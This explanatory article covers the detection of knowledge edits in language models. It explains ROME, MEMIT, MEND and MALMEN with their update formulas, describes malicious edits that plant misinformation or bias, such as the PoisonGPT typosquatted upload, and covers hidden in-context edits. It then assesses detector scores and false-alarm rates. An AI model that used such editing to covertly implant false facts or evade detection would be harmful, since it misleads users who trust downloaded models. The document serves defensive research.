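# Detecting knowledge edits in language models from hidden states and output probabilities

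## What a knowledge edit is and what the detector must decide

Knowledge editing techniques change a language model's answer to prompts about one fact without retraining the model. Each such change is called a knowledge edit, and ideally it leaves all other answers unchanged. A developer can use these techniques to replace a former chancellor's name with the current chancellor's. They can also insert false statements, and a person who later downloads the model has no record of the change.

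In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), Paul Youssef, Zhixue Zhao, Christin Seifert and Jörg Schlötterer asked whether an edited answer can be recognised from the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They released a first version in May 2024 as *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models*, retitled it in February 2025 and published it that April at NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Their name for the task, DEED, comes from the opening words of the first title.

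### How a model returns a fact

Research on knowledge editing represents a fact as a triplet (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" gives the subject and relation, and a model that learned the fact in pre-training continues with the object, "Paris". An edit could make the model continue with "Berlin" instead. *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* writes this edit as E(s, r, o, o′, p), where o is the old object, o′ is the new one and p is the prompt used to make the edit. A good edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves other facts unchanged, so "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is" should also produce "Berlin", while "The Louvre is in the city of" should still produce "Paris".

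The model first breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward module, a small two-step network that works on each position separately. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Information flows only from left to right, so only the last token, here "of", can draw on the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model converts this token's hidden state into output probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. A successful edit makes "Berlin" the most probable token. Youssef and colleagues take their evidence from the last token's hidden state after the last layer and from the 1,000 highest output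 probabilities.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested where facts enter this computation by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which hides the subject from the later layers, and then restored one clean hidden state at a time to measure how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that middle-layer feed-forward modules retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", and that attention in later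 layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

### Four ways to write in a new answer

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes a single matrix in a single middle layer. A feed-forward module multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The output of the first step, after a nonlinear function, is a vector k, which the researchers treat as a key standing for the subject. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. If the columns of a matrix K are all the keys that the layer serves, and the columns of V are the matching values, then W behaves like a store that satisfies WK ≈ V with as little squared error as possible. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK close to V and also satisfies Ŵk∗ = v∗ exactly, for one new pair of key and value. The solution is

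Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

k∗ is the key for "Eiffel Tower", and v∗ is a value that leads the model to "Berlin". C = KKᵀ records which directions are common among the existing keys. Since nobody has the full list of keys, the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column vector equal to the difference between the desired value and the value the old matrix gives, divided by a single number. That number cancels when Ŵ is multiplied by k∗, so the result is exactly v∗. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. The factor C⁻¹ keeps this product small along directions that many stored keys share, so facts about other subjects mostly survive. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing because the added term is one column times one row, which is a matrix of rank one.

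To find k∗, ROME runs the subject through the model after each of 50 short random prefixes and averages the keys at the subject's last token. To find v∗, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes "Berlin" as likely as possible after the prompt, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

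ROME's success does not prove that the fact was stored in the layer it changes. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues, which found that causal tracing gives little guidance on which layer is best to edit. This matters little for detection, because ROME changes the layer wherever the fact was stored.

MEMIT extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, compute the change to a matrix as

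Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, R holds the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones, and C₀ stands for the keys already in the store, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes the equality to a least-squares fit. That relaxation is what allows a direct solution for a whole batch.

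MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion weights) are layers 3 to 8. It first computes a target hidden state at layer 8 for each fact. It then changes the layers in order, starting with layer 3, which closes a sixth of the gap to the target. Layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Because each change alters the input to the layers above, the algorithm recomputes the hidden states after every step. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT and in 21.0% with ROME, which was applied one edit at a time.

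ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods. MEND and MALMEN are meta-learning methods, in which a separately trained network produces the weight change. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to make "Berlin" more likely. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is one column times one row, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ is the gradient at its output. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, use this to keep their editor networks small. An editor network takes the two vectors instead of the full matrix and returns altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The new matrix is W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. For several tokens, the method sums the δ̃ũᵀ terms.

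To train the editor networks, the researchers repeatedly make an edit, then test the edited model on a paraphrase and on an unrelated prompt. The training penalises a wrong answer to the paraphrase and any change in the output probabilities on the unrelated prompt. It updates only the editor networks, leaving the language model's original weights fixed.

Summing works badly for large batches. Shifts that MEND computes for different facts can pull the same weights in opposite directions and cancel out, as Tan and colleagues argue. Their method, MALMEN, asks what each shift Sⱼ would have done to its own key uⱼ, namely change the value by dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ, and then looks for one shift that does nearly the same for every key:

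S∗ = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The columns of D are the dⱼ and those of U are the uⱼ, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a learned number that keeps the inverse stable. The formula has the same form as MEMIT's, but its targets come from a trained network. MALMEN can edit hundreds of times more facts than MEND with the same network design. *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* observes that meta-learning methods generally change the last few layers, while locate-and-edit methods change the middle ones. The two groups may therefore leave different traces where the detector takes its measurements.

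### Why anyone would need to detect an edit

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the fullest argument that these methods are dangerous. Free software libraries offer the main methods with example code, and most of the methods need only one example per fact. Once MEND's editor networks are trained, it can make ten edits to LLaMA-7B in less than seven seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. ROME changes at most 1% of the weights, and the edited model runs no slower than before. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lets users upload a modified model without checking their account of how they made it. An attacker could fine-tune a model to summarise news, honestly advertise it as a better summariser, and secretly insert a few political falsehoods.

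In *PoisonGPT*, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security demonstrated a version of this attack. They used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded the edited model under "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not indicate that the model had been altered. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, since changing one fact about the moon landing should have little effect on a test of toxic language.

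In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared general knowledge and reasoning before and after a single malicious edit and judged the edit highly stealthy. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report, in *EditRisk-Bench*, that malicious edits largely preserve general capabilities. The attacks often succeed. Using ROME, Chen and colleagues got Llama3-8b to repeat commonsense misinformation in 90% of cases, up from 1%. They also found that injecting one sentence about women and mathematics made the model's answers to unrelated questions more biased, including questions about race, so a narrow edit can have wide effects that an ordinary capability test misses.

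Some of the objections are reasonable. Certain single edits with ROME make a model output nonsense, and long series of edits with ROME or MEMIT can destroy its other knowledge. Such damage would expose the attacker, but Youssef and colleagues argue in their position paper that later versions of the methods avoid most of it. Another objection is that most people use commercial chatbots whose makers control the weights. They accept this, but note that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers and customers then receive the output second-hand. The risk is therefore concentrated in open models from unfamiliar sources, where users can also access the hidden states and run a detector.

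### The task

Formally, the detector is given a pool of facts {k₁, …, kₙ} and a model M that contains unknown edits. Each fact kᵢ = (sᵢ, rᵢ, oᵢ, pᵢ) consists of a subject, a relation, the object that the model returns and the prompt that retrieves it. The detector must label each fact *edited* or *unedited*. In the running example, the correct label is *edited* for the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and *unedited* for the Louvre in Paris. The prompts are paraphrases because the person running the test would not know the attacker's wording.

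Someone has to choose the facts in the pool, and the detector does not examine edits to facts outside it. In a later paper, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, the same group (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) called this assumption "highly impractical" and tried instead to recover the edited object from the weights alone.

The label *edited* means that an answer came from an edit, whether or not the answer is true. The detector should therefore flag an edit that corrects an outdated model by replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany, and it should label an error the model learned from its training text as *unedited*. The label also doesn't indicate the intent behind an edit. Separating benign edits from misinformation, bias or offensive content is a further problem, which Li and colleagues took up after the first version of the detection paper appeared.

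The definition also assumes that someone has edited the model. On an unedited model, the detector would still assign labels, and any fact it labeled as edited would be a false positive. *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* lists determining whether a model "has undergone any edits at all" as future work.

All of this assumes that the original weights are unavailable. An edited matrix is the original matrix plus an update, so anyone with both versions can find the update by subtraction. If the difference is zero everywhere, the matrix was not edited, and after a ROME edit the difference is the rank-one term. To check the Eiffel Tower fact, one could give both models the same prompt and compare their answers. GPT-J was public, so a suspicious user could have detected PoisonGPT this way. The hypothetical news summariser is harder to check because honest fine-tuning may also have changed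 much of the model, in which case the difference in weights would combine those changes with the edit. Youssef and colleagues therefore assume in the tracing paper that the original version of the edited matrix is unavailable.

The detection study covers only methods that alter the model's own weights, for a similar reason. Other editing methods leave those weights unchanged and attach something to the model. SERAC keeps new facts in a separate memory, with a classifier that detects when a prompt concerns one of them; GRACE stores replacement values that an adaptor substitutes between layers; MELO inserts small blocks of extra weights. A user who distrusts such a model can remove the edits by removing the attachment. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and an attacker could use it to plant a fact, but it takes more resources and can damage the model's other knowledge. The study leaves detecting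 fine-tuned edits to future work.

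## Building the detector step by step

The detector learns from examples, so building it requires facts whose labels are certain. Youssef and colleagues got these by making the edits themselves. They applied four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN) to each of two open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using facts from two datasets. This gave 16 settings, with 1,000 edits in each. They considered 1,000 edits realistic for a malicious attack, and found that attempting more did not reliably produce more successful edits.

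### Making the edits

One of the datasets, zsRE, has 244,173 question-and-answer items for training and 27,644 for validation. Each item includes a rephrased question, made by translating the original into another language and back. One item asks in what capacity Andrea Guatelli played football, and its rephrasing asks about soccer. The other dataset, CounterFact, supplies false statements for editing. Its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. In one record, Ramon Magsaysay, a former president of the Philippines, is a citizen of Sweden. The paraphrase for this edit rewords the prompt and puts unrelated text, "Marquez Rubio, Juan Carlos (2002)", in front of it, so the edit has to work despite both changes.

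With MEMIT and MALMEN, the researchers inserted all 1,000 facts into one copy of the model. In preliminary experiments, making that many edits with ROME left the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they made a single ROME edit, stored the hidden states they needed and went back to the original model for the next fact. They also ran MEND one edit at a time, to keep its success rate high. Because each ROME model contains one edit and the MEMIT model contains 1,000, any difference in how easily the detector finds their edits could come from the method, the number of edits or both.

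### Choosing the examples

Many edits fail, and a failed edit is no use as an example of an edited answer. The researchers kept an edit only if the new object was the model's most probable answer to a paraphrase of the editing prompt:

o′ = argmaxₒ P(o | p′(s, r)),

where p′ is the paraphrase. Out of 1,000 edits in each setting, these numbers passed:

| Model | Dataset | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | MALMEN |
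|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 736 | 324 | 765 | 832 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 722 | 417 | 756 | 127 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | 876 | 800 | 822 | 878 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 837 | 622 | 758 | 297 |

This filter is stricter than the usual success score for CounterFact, which requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one. By the usual score, 44.8% of MALMEN's edits to GPT-2 XL carry over to paraphrases, but only 127 of the 1,000 pass the filter. Nearly all the answers that pass rank first because of the edit. *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* reports that the new object was already the unedited model's top answer for only six CounterFact facts with GPT-J and nine with GPT-2 XL, and for none from zsRE.

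The filter also affects what the detector can learn, because it removes weak edits, in which the new answer is less probable than another one. The remaining edits therefore tend to have high output probabilities. The training and test sets both exclude edits that work with the attacker's exact prompt but fail on the paraphrase.

The researchers added an equal number of unedited facts to the surviving edits. *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* describes these as facts from the same dataset that were not used for editing. The researchers do not require the model to know these facts, either there or in the published paper.

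That omission could matter, because the unedited GPT-J answers only 26.1% of zsRE's unrelated test questions correctly. If the unedited facts in the detection set are similar, many of the model's answers to them are guesses. A detector could then score well partly by separating high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and it might mislabel a fact the model learned well in pre-training as edited.

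To check the examples, Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier on the same two groups of facts, using inputs from the unedited model. Its F1 was between 46.2% and 49.8%, about what guessing would give, so the facts chosen for editing did not differ noticeably from the others beforehand. The check cannot settle the question of confidence, because the model had no special confidence in the new answers before it was edited.

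The smallest setting, MALMEN on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, determines the training set size for every setting. Its training set contains 63 of its 127 successful edits and 63 unedited facts, for a total of 126 examples. Its test set contains the other 64 edits and 64 unedited facts, for a total of 128. To keep scores comparable, the other settings also train on 126 examples and test on the remaining facts, which number 1,630 for MALMEN on GPT-J with zsRE. In the smallest test set, each edited fact that the detector misses lowers recall by 1.6 percentage points.

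### Reading the features

The builder now runs each paraphrased prompt through the edited model and records the classifier's inputs, called features. In GPT-2 XL, there are 2,600 of these: the 1,600 numbers in the last token's hidden state after the last layer, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The probabilities show how strongly the model favours its top answer, but not what that answer is. Youssef and colleagues tested the hidden state and the probabilities separately and together, since a user without full access to a model may still be able to obtain its output probabilities.

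Edits probably leave a trace in both the hidden states and the output probabilities. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes the new object as likely as possible, and they usually make it more likely than the original answer was before the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,000 facts. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers a mean probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the new answers 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT.

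The effect was much weaker in LLaMA-3.2, a newer model with 3 billion weights. ROME raised the mean probability eightfold, but only from 0.000025 to 0.0002. The increase was 3.8 standard deviations in GPT-2 XL and about a third of one in LLaMA-3.2. A detector that relies on probabilities may therefore have a weaker signal in newer models than in the two older models Youssef and colleagues used to build theirs.

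Holmov and colleagues also found that edits to different facts depend on many of the same weights. They trained a mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero in the edited matrix. A single mask that zeroed 10% of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the edited one again in GPT-2 XL for 82% of ROME edits not used to train it. In their account, an edit adds an amplified signal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers relies on that signal too heavily, which suppresses the original answer without erasing it. A shared mechanism would explain how a classifier trained on a few dozen edits can recognise others.

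Edited facts also differ from known facts in their hidden states. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared edited facts with facts the model already knew about the same object. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to London, for instance, a known fact might be that the River Thames flows through London. From the middle layers onwards, the hidden states for the edited fact diverged from those for the known facts. When the hidden state at every layer was converted into output probabilities, the probability of the new object rose sharply in the middle layers for edited facts and soon levelled off, whereas for known facts it rose gradually. However, the hidden states for the known facts came from the unedited model, and a detector has to tell the two kinds of fact apart inside one edited model.

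Youssef and colleagues examined that harder case with linear discriminant analysis, which reduces each hidden state to one number by projecting it onto the direction that best separates two labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. In the unedited GPT-J, the two groups of zsRE facts overlapped. They separated clearly after editing with ROME and less clearly after MEMIT. After MEND or MALMEN they still overlapped, and two other ways of plotting the hidden states did not separate them either.

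The editing methods ranked differently by output probability. In GPT-J with CounterFact, ROME and MEND raised the probabilities of edited facts the most, followed by MEMIT and MALMEN. But MEND also raised the probabilities of unedited facts, so a high probability is weaker evidence of a MEND edit. The probabilities of edited and unedited facts were closest with MALMEN.

The meta-learning methods, MEND and MALMEN, also affect unrelated facts more than ROME and MEMIT do. On unrelated CounterFact prompts, the unedited GPT-J gives the true object a higher probability than the false one in 81.0% of cases. This falls to 79.4% after ROME and 78.8% after MEMIT, but to 70.4% after MEND and 66.2% after MALMEN. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the meta-learning methods are harder to detect because they leave a smaller gap between edited and unedited facts.

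### Training the classifier

The classifier is AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, here decision trees, into a stronger one. A very simple tree might label an example *edited* if the highest output probability is above 0.6. One such rule makes many mistakes, so AdaBoost trains the trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, set out the formulas. Every training example has a weight, and at the start all the weights are equal. In round t the algorithm trains a tree and computes its weighted error εₜ, the share of the total weight that belongs to examples the tree mislabels. The tree then receives a vote of

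αₜ = ln((1 − εₜ) / εₜ).

A tree that does no better than chance has an error of one half and a vote of zero. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each mislabelled example by exp(αₜ), which equals (1 − εₜ)/εₜ, and trains another tree. After the last round, each new fact gets the label with the larger total vote.

Suppose the first tree mislabels 42 of the 126 training examples. Its error is one third, its vote is ln 2 (about 0.69), and the weight of each of the 42 examples doubles. Together they now weigh as much as the 84 examples the tree got right. The same tree would have an error of one half on the new weights, so the next tree has to find a different pattern. If the second tree's error is one tenth, its vote is ln 9 (about 2.2), roughly three times the vote of the first.

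Trees suit this mixture of features because they compare one input at a time with a threshold, so hidden-state values and probabilities don't need rescaling. But there are about twenty times as many inputs as training examples, so some inputs will separate the 63 edited facts from the 63 unedited ones by coincidence. A good score on the training set would therefore mean little, which is why the detector is tested on facts that are not in it.

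More training examples help only a little. With output probabilities as the only features, F1 for detecting MEMIT edits to GPT-J on zsRE rose from 85.4% with 50 training examples to 87.2% with 300.

The first version of *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* used logistic regression on hidden states alone. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the fact is edited. The researchers added an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and helps when inputs far outnumber examples. The published version instead uses AdaBoost, which it presents as a simple baseline. In the later study by Li and colleagues, logistic regression did better.

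### Which layer to read

The last layer is seldom the best place to take the hidden state from. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each layer's hidden states, but only for ROME and MEMIT, because hidden states had worked poorly for MEND and MALMEN. Their layer numbers are positions in the list of hidden states and are two higher than the usual ones, so MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J appear as 5 to 10.

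The classifiers did little better than guessing before the edited layer, and their scores began to rise at that layer or shortly after it. In this numbering, ROME edits layer 7 of GPT-J. On CounterFact, F1 rose from 45% at that layer to 57% at layer 8, 76% at layer 10 and 89% at layer 13. A short delay makes sense because ROME acts at the subject's last token, and attention then has to carry the change to the end of the prompt, the position the detector uses.

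The scores then stayed high until the last layer, where most dropped. On GPT-J with CounterFact, the penultimate layer gave an F1 of 90% for ROME and 72% for MEMIT, compared with 85% and 67% for the last layer. The penultimate layer scored higher than the last in seven of the eight combinations of model, dataset and method, and the same in the other. Youssef and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT may cause the model to settle on the object unusually early, which would fit the sharp mid-layer rise that Jeong and colleagues observed.

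They still used the last layer for their main AdaBoost detector. A new detector could use the penultimate layer with no extra work, but the comparison used a different classifier and only hidden states, so the gain might not carry over. If the layer is chosen by comparing scores across all of them, part of the best layer's lead will be due to chance, so the final test needs facts that weren't used to choose it.

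## How well it detects edits and how to read the scores

The detector finds nearly all ROME edits, but in its weakest setting it does little better than a coin toss on MEND edits. Youssef and colleagues measure its performance by F1, which combines two numbers. Precision (p) is the share of flagged facts that really are edited, and recall (r) is the share of edited facts that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2pr/(p + r), which is high only when both are high. In the same-model test, the training and test facts share a base model, an editing method and a dataset. With hidden states and output probabilities together, the classifier reached these F1 scores, in per cent:

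| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None (unedited model) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The last row is the control, which uses the same facts but takes its readings from the unedited model. It does no better than chance, so the scores in the other rows depend on something the editing changed.

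In seven of the eight pairs, the score is higher on zsRE than on CounterFact. Youssef and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that zsRE's prompts are questions. A model trained only to continue text can follow a question in many ways, so an edit that forces a direct answer may be easier to detect. CounterFact's prompts stop just before the object, where even an unedited model can often predict a natural next word.

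### Why ROME and MEMIT are easier to detect

MEND and MALMEN leave a smaller gap in probability between edited and unedited facts. Youssef and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the lower detection scores on these two methods, and their measurements support it. They also suggest that the depth of the edit matters, since both are meta-learning methods that change later layers. That remains a guess, because no experiment applied one method at different depths.

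The family of the editing method affects how well edits are detected, even when the number of edits is the same. For the two methods that made single edits, F1 is 17 to 39 percentage points higher with ROME than with MEND. For the two that made 1,000 edits at once, it is 4 to 16 points higher with MEMIT than with MALMEN.

### Which features carry the signal

Hidden states alone work well for detecting ROME edits, with F1 between 86.0% and 96.8%, and moderately well for MEMIT. They are nearly useless for the meta-learning methods. On zsRE, the classifier detected MALMEN edits with an F1 of 49.7% in GPT-J and 48.5% in GPT-2 XL, about the same as in the control. Output probabilities alone are more dependable, with an F1 of at least 65.2% in every setting. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the probabilities coming from the last step of the model's computation.

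Output probabilities alone gave a higher F1 than probabilities combined with hidden states in six of the sixteen settings, including all four with MEND. The largest difference was for MEND on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, where F1 was 73.0% with probabilities alone and 53.6% with both. For MEND on GPT-J with CounterFact, adding the probabilities to the hidden states left precision, recall and F1 unchanged. The decision trees probably didn't use the probabilities there, even though the probabilities alone would have raised F1 from 59.4% to 76.5%. They may instead have used hidden-state values that matched the training labels by coincidence. Youssef and colleagues leave better ways of combining the features to future work. For now, probabilities alone are the better choice for detecting MEND edits.

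A classifier can also learn to detect edits from output probabilities with few training examples. With only ten, it detected ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE with an F1 of 94.5%, compared with 96.2% after 300. Youssef and colleagues describe performance as levelling off after about 50 examples, which fits most of their results. An exception is GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where F1 for MEMIT edits rose from 58.6% with 50 examples to 72.8% with 150. For a new model, it is therefore worth plotting F1 against the number of training examples before settling on a small training set.

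### What an F1 score means on a balanced test

Half the facts in each test set are edited, so a detector that flags every fact has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7% without any skill. A detector with no skill can also score far lower. When Youssef and colleagues trained the control classifier for GPT-J and CounterFact on ten examples, using probabilities, its F1 was 22.8% because it flagged few facts. Its accuracy, the share of facts it labelled correctly, was 49.3%. Accuracy is easier to interpret here because guessing gives 50% however often the detector flags a fact.

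Anyone can recover the accuracy from the published precision and recall. On a balanced set, the false-alarm rate f, the share of unedited facts that the detector flags, is

f = r(1 − p)/p,

and the accuracy is (r + 1 − f)/2. For MEND on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, p is 0.551 and r is 0.522 when the classifier uses both kinds of feature. That makes f about 0.425 and the accuracy about 55%. Although the F1 of 53.6% is well below the 66.7% for flagging everything, the detector is slightly better than guessing. The same conversion for other settings gives:

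| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J, zsRE | 98.6 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 1.4 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, CounterFact | 79.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 20.4 | 78.2 |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact, both features | 55.1 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 42.5 | 54.8 |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact, probabilities only | 60.7 | 91.5 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Flag everything | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

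In the two MEND rows, the F1 gain overstates the benefit of dropping the hidden states. F1 rises by 19 points but accuracy by only 11, because the probabilities-only detector flags nearly all the edited facts but also most of the unedited ones.

### When edits are rare

A real model is unlikely to have edits in half of the facts that someone checks. Suppose a user tests 10,000 facts, 100 of which an attacker has edited. Youssef and colleagues don't calculate the results for this case, but readers can do so from the paper's figures if they assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

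The detector for ROME edits to GPT-J, trained on zsRE, would find about 97 of the 100 edits and wrongly flag about 137 (1.4%) of the 9,900 unedited facts. About 40% of its flags would be correct, compared with 98.6% on the balanced test. The detector for MEMIT edits to GPT-J, trained on CounterFact, would find about 77 edits and wrongly flag about 2,000 unedited facts, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

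If the pool contains k unedited facts for every edited one, the detector raises k(1 − p)/p false alarms for every edit it finds, where p is the precision on the balanced test. Half the flags are right when this number equals one, which happens at about 70 unedited facts per edited fact for the ROME detector and at fewer than four for the MEMIT detector. The MEMIT detector is therefore of little use for screening thousands of facts, but it could help with a short list of statements that a user already has reason to distrust.

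Even the good result for ROME is uncertain. The test set contained 813 unedited facts and, judging by the published scores, the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone could mean anywhere from about 70 to 240 false alarms among 9,900 facts. The ROME scores also come from models with one edit each, and Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the number of edits affects detection. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more edits, and they give results for only one threshold.

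### Does the detector measure confidence?

Youssef and colleagues attribute the separation of hidden states after ROME and MEMIT to the model's high confidence in edited facts, so the detector may be measuring little more than confidence. That would explain why ten examples are nearly enough for ROME. It would also explain why detection from probabilities alone has high recall but many false alarms for MEND, which raises the probabilities of unedited facts too. If GPT-J is almost certain that Paris is the capital of France, a detector that measures confidence might flag that answer as an edit.

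The control cannot settle this because it uses the model before editing. Youssef and colleagues came closer with a harder test, in which they paired every edited fact in the test set with an unedited fact that has the same object, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" with "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". They ran this test only on GPT-J, with MEMIT and MALMEN.

For MEMIT, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on zsRE and from 77.9% to 72.8% on CounterFact. The decline on zsRE is worse than the F1 scores suggest. Recall rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.1%, but precision fell from 87.7% to 58.5%. By the formula above, the detector flagged about 65% of unedited facts as edited, up from about 13%, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 63%. For MALMEN, F1 fell from 76.0% to 57.7% on zsRE and from 62.0% to 59.8% on CounterFact.

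Youssef and colleagues believe the task became harder because the hidden states for the two groups became more similar. The model's confidence could also be responsible. They describe the shared object as the model's prediction, and if so, the unedited facts in this test are ones where the model gives the dataset's answer. It probably gives many of those answers with more confidence than it has in a typical zsRE answer. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing edited facts with unedited facts that have equally high probabilities, which the study doesn't do.

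Li and colleagues had a related problem when identifying types of edits. Unedited facts were the hardest of their six classes to recognise, and their classifiers tended to label them as edited. One classifier, which used the text and the token probabilities, labelled an ordinary, unedited answer about becoming an adult film star as a harmful edit. Five of the answer's first six tokens had probabilities above 0.9. The same classifier labelled an edited answer about tax fraud as unedited, and that answer's first token had a probability of only 0.06. Li and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may have misled the classifier both times. These examples illustrate how the failure can happen. They don't establish how often it does, because they are two of nine errors chosen as illustrations and the study used other editing methods.

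Until someone runs the matched comparison, a user can roughly check a new detector by testing it on facts the model is sure to have learned in pre-training, such as the capitals of large countries. If the detector flags many of these as edited, its flags on other confident answers are weak evidence of an edit.

### When only an interface is available

Commercial APIs don't expose a model's hidden states, but some return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms. Youssef and colleagues therefore repeated the probabilities-only test with the top ten tokens instead of the top 1,000. In GPT-J, F1 never fell by more than 0.7 points and often rose slightly. Results for GPT-2 XL varied more, with the largest drop, 9.4 points, for MALMEN with CounterFact. However, this is the smallest test set, and the fall in recall there amounts to nine facts.

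Youssef and colleagues conclude that their detector would also work on proprietary models that return ten probabilities. But training it for these models is difficult, because the examples have to come from an edited copy of the model or of a closely related model, and outsiders cannot run ROME without the model's weights.

They can, however, make the examples themselves if the edit is in the prompt. In-context knowledge editing (IKE) leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the user's question, along with a few demonstrations of how to answer in line with such facts. A company that resells access to a model could add this text without the customer seeing it. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such edits from the ten highest probabilities for the next token. They recorded these probabilities for 2,000 CounterFact prompts,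 each with and without an editing text, and trained a logistic regression on half of the resulting 4,000 examples. On the other half, F1 was 86.5% for GPT-2 XL, 82.8% for GPT-J and 83.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with 8 billion weights.

Every question appears in both groups, so the classifier cannot have relied on the topic. But the unedited prompts had no added text, so the classifier may have learned to detect any relevant passage before the question, including a document that a service looked up and added for honest reasons. The study did not test prompts with harmless added text. Even apart from this, the precision and recall for Llama 3.1 8B imply a false-alarm rate of about 21%, so a customer who checks many answers would face the same problem when edits are rare.

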